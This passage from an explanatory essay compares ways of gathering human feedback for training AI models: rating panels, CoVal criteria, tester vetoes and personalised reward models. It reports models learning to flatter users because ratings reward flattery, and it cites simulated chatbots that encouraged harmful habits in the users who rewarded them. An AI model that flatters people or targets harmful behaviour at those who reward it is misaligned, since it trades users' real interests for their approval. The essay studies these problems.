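In a panel, the organiser chooses the people and decides how many judgments each one gives. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four replies to each prompt. The busiest participant could therefore have at most four times the influence of the least busy, compared with 100 times in the invented population.

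On average, participants agreed with the Model Spec Ranker about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by these disagreements, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. The advice of a panel of this kind is not binding, and OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to the most fundamental rules.

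For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited a larger research panel of 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person was asked to hold six conversations with language models and score the replies from 1 to 100. Because everyone had the same quota, the 7% of participants who used language models every day contributed only about 7% of the 8,011 conversations.

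Each score is linked to an anonymous code and a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can reweight the data as they choose. The participants wrote their own prompts, but the models had to answer in 50 words or fewer. The sample was also disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Panels like this are relatively inexpensive. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so they were paid about £15,750 in total for 68,371 scored replies. But a company can't commission a panel for every kind of request, and this one produced far fewer examples than the million Meta had to train its model for predicting hearts.

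A panel reduces the error from momentary approval but doesn't remove it. Panellists rank replies to other people's questions, so flattery should tempt them less. In Cheng and colleagues' study, Reddit readers judging other people's quarrels told people they were wrong much more often than the models did. Still, panellists answer within minutes and never see the consequences. OpenAI lists two related limits of its own study: participants lacked time to deliberate, and they judged replies without weighing one principle against another.

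Asking people for reasons may bring their answers closer to their considered judgment. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had the same pool of participants write criteria for good replies. For a prompt in which a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued, participants wanted the assistant to warn of the legal penalties and challenge the stereotype. They rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). A reply's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets. Each weight is proportional to the criterion's average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average rating.

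To check the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. The higher-scoring reply ranked above the other a little over 60% of the time, both among people who had helped write the criteria and among newcomers. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons, so they are useful but far from precise. The shorter version of the criteria also favours the panel's dominant views. OpenAI has released the data for research and has not reported training a product on it.

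### People who can stop a launch

OpenAI has promised to let expert testers block a launch. The case for doing so rests on one well-documented episode, the GPT-4o update. OpenAI describes its testers as experienced model designers who have "internalized the Model Spec". That makes them good at spotting departures from the company's intentions, but they are few, and none is a typical user.

A veto by testers only controls which finished models are released. The feedback and the reward stay the same, so if the ratings keep favouring flattery, testers will have to reject one candidate after another, under the same commercial pressure that led OpenAI to overrule testers' doubts in April 2025.

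### Personalisation

The remedies so far all aim to improve a single assistant, but people would still disagree if every rating were careful and every user counted equally. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) illustrates this with 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. One group wants concise replies of 20–35 words, another wants detailed replies of 60–90 words, and the third wants technical replies of 40–60 words. All the raters judge about the same number of prompts, so a cap on ratings per user would change nothing. A reply of average length, about 50 words, would suit the technical group and disappoint the other two. The paper's method keeps the groups' preferences separate when training the reward model.

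*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) adapts the reward to each person. The reward model learns features that replies can have, and each user gets a weight for every feature. If one feature is flattery, a heavy user who likes it has a positive weight and a light user who dislikes it has a negative one. The heavy user's 100 ratings then mainly affect that user's own weights.

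The paper tests this on simulated people who like or dislike each of 13 features. An ordinary reward model predicted their choices less accurately the more their tastes varied. The adaptive model's accuracy barely changed, provided it learned at least 32 features. In one comparison, it adapted to each new person using 30 examples from that person.

Most users would take a very long time to supply 30 examples. Someone who rates 0.6% of replies, as the programmers who used Google's internal assistant did, would need to receive 5,000 replies. Until then, the system has to rely on what it learned from other people, and heavy users may have supplied most of that. Personalisation by ratings therefore works soonest for heavy users, who least need protection from other people's tastes.

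Personalization also does nothing about momentary approval, and can make it matter more. Suppose an assistant adapted perfectly in the invented population, flattering the 20 heavy users and giving everyone else plain answers. If messages follow the same pattern as ratings, average approval per message would reach 80%, the highest so far, and two-thirds of all replies would be flattering. In a shared model, other people's dislike of flattery limits how much any one person receives, and a personal model removes that limit. Williams and colleagues showed how this could go wrong with simulated chatbots that encouraged harmful habits only in the 2% of users who rewarded it.

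Letting people choose settings is safer than inferring their tastes from clicks. OpenAI has described this form of personalisation, with written instructions and a choice of default personalities. A person choosing "candid" from a menu isn't reacting to a particular compliment, so the choice may be closer to their considered judgment. But people's settings and clicks can conflict. Kirk and colleagues asked participants in advance what they valued in an assistant, then asked after each conversation why they had preferred a reply. The answers were only weakly correlated, although the researchers note that the models or the task design may be partly responsible. If someone chooses "candid" and then gives a thumbs-down to every candid reply, a system that also learns from that person's clicks will gradually undo the setting.
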